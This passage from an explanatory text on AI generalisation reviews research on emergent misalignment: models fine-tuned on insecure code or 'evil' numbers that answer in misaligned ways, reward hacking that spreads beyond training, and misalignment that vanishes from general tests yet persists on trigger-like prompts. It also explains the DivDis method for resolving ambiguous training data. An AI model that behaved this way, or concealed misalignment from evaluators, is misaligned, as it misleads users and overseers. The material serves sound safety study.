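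*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a trained behaviour appeared inside and outside the fine-tuning subject. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell close to one straight line across model families and sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers gave a shallower line, and models learned the task well with less misalignment elsewhere.

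The training context also affects how widely a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instructed models to play a character, such as a playful mentor, and trained the target behaviour under that instruction. The behaviour spread more widely when the researchers had first trained the character to respond more like the model's default. For the mentor, the gap measuring how far reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) stayed within the training context fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

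These findings do not yet establish a single cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody has tested them against one another.

### Whether the broad answer was unreasonable

Suppose a reader has the 6,000 insecure answers and three hypotheses about who wrote them. Before reading, the reader gives 98% to a helpful programmer, 0.5% to someone who sabotages only code, and 1.5% to someone who harms people whenever possible. A helpful programmer would almost never hide a flaw in every answer, so the examples rule that hypothesis out. The two harmful hypotheses predict the examples equally well, so the odds between them stay at one to three. The reader should now give 75% to someone who harms people whenever possible, but only because of the starting odds, since all the examples were code.

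If the user had asked for insecure code, all three writers might have supplied it. The examples would then be no evidence against the helpful programmer, whose probability would stay at the original 98%. This matches the pattern in the controls. However, the starting odds are invented, and the match does not show that a language model performs this calculation.

In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, the broad inference looks like an even better guess about where the data came from, because an evil instruction really had produced it. They had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned models on the numbers. The numbers often included ones with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data.

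So the broad extrapolation can be a reasonable inference about a writer and still be the wrong output. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't want to know what whoever wrote its fine-tuning data would have said. By the earlier standards, the answer can be correct under a stated assumption but fail to serve the purpose of the person who set the task. In the simpler coin example, "go right" was no worse a summary of the reward in the original levels than "go to the coin", and it was wrong only because the designers intended the agent to go to the coin.

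### Keeping several rules and checking where they disagree

A designer can look for several rules that fit the training data and find out where they differ, instead of letting training pick one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose DivDis, a method that needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs of the new kind. For the cows and camels, the unlabelled pictures should include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

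1. Build a network with one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head makes its own predictions. Lee and colleagues usually used two.
2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
3. At the same time, penalise the heads if their predictions on the unlabelled pictures depend on one another.
4. Keep each head's overall share of "cow" and "camel" near an expected value, so that no head can satisfy the penalty by calling every new picture a cow.
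5. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The full loss for the first four steps is

$$\sum_i F(h_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i<j} I(h_i, h_j) \;+\; \beta \sum_i S(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is a head, F is its loss on the training labels, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, and S measures how far a head's shares of "cow" and "camel" are from the expected ones. The designer chooses the weights α and β. Mutual information is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. Lee and colleagues penalise it, rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always reversed another's answer on the new pictures would disagree completely while using the same cue. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an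 animal head and a background head agree on half the pictures and have zero mutual information. A head and its exact opposite have the largest possible value for two equally common labels, about 0.69.

DivDis passed 75% accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle pictures, where ordinary training and two methods for resisting misleading cues did no better than guessing. On a version of Waterbirds whose training pictures showed only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, it reached 82.4% for the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%. D'Amour and colleagues found that different seeds can produce different models, but apparently the models don't differ enough when one cue is much easier to learn.

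DivDis also did well on tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, with 90.4% accuracy against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. Its results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, were much weaker. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of DivDis and JTT, a method that gives extra weight to examples the network first gets wrong. "Group labels" means the researchers chose the training settings using labels for the misleading cue, and "average" means they used only overall accuracy.

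| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis is clearly better than JTT when nobody has labelled the misleading cue. When the cue is labelled, JTT performs as well as DivDis on bird images and much better on face images.

The last step can only choose among the heads that training produced. Suppose the cow photographs also carry one photographer's watermark. One head might learn the background and the other the watermark, and neither would follow the animal. If the three cues are unrelated in the new pictures, each head will be right about half the time. The labels will show that both rules are bad, but not what the right rule is. Training more heads makes it more likely that one of them learns a good rule. In a toy problem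 with two inputs, 20 heads together covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the data, but photographs allow far more rules than that.

The penalty can also push training away from the right rule. If 90% of the new cows stand on grass and 90% of the new camels on sand, a head that correctly identifies the animal and a head that relies on the background will agree on 90% of pictures. With equal numbers of each animal, their mutual information is about 0.37 nats, so the method penalises the pair of heads a designer would want. The method also needs unlabelled pictures from the setting where the rules will conflict, and there are none for a kind of input nobody collected.

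### Who should settle the choice

A designer often knows which cue the label is about and can crop out backgrounds or write the rule down, but it is hard to notice that another rule also fits the training data. Lee and colleagues cite chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place to treat it. A classifier that learns to find the drain does worse on the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Any radiologist would reject that rule if told about it, but the training and test scores don't reveal it. Lee and colleagues suggest showing a person which part of each picture a head relies on. In the digit-and-vehicle task, one such picture was enough to identify the head that used the vehicle, with no new labels.

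More data can settle a conflict that the designer has missed, but only if the data include inputs on which the two rules disagree. The 2% of levels with moved coins did this, and Lee and colleagues sometimes needed only one label to choose between two heads. Another million pictures of cows on grass would not help, because both rules fit them. For language models, adding harmless examples may only appear to help. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that after diluting the bad data or fine-tuning on good data afterwards, the misalignment could disappear from general tests but remain on prompts that resembled the original training data.

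A system that keeps several rules can also abstain and ask a person when the rules disagree, however confident each rule is. How much the person has to label depends on how often the rules disagree. If two rules disagree on 2% of 10,000 pictures, the person has 200 to label. At the 25% rate at which pairs of BiT models disagreed on ObjectNet, it would be 2,500. If the rules all make the same mistake on an input, they agree and the system won't ask. The person also has to know what the task was meant to reward. Almost anyone knows this for a picture of a cow on sand, but if the choice is between a yellow gem and a red line, only the person who set the task could say, and they may never have decided.
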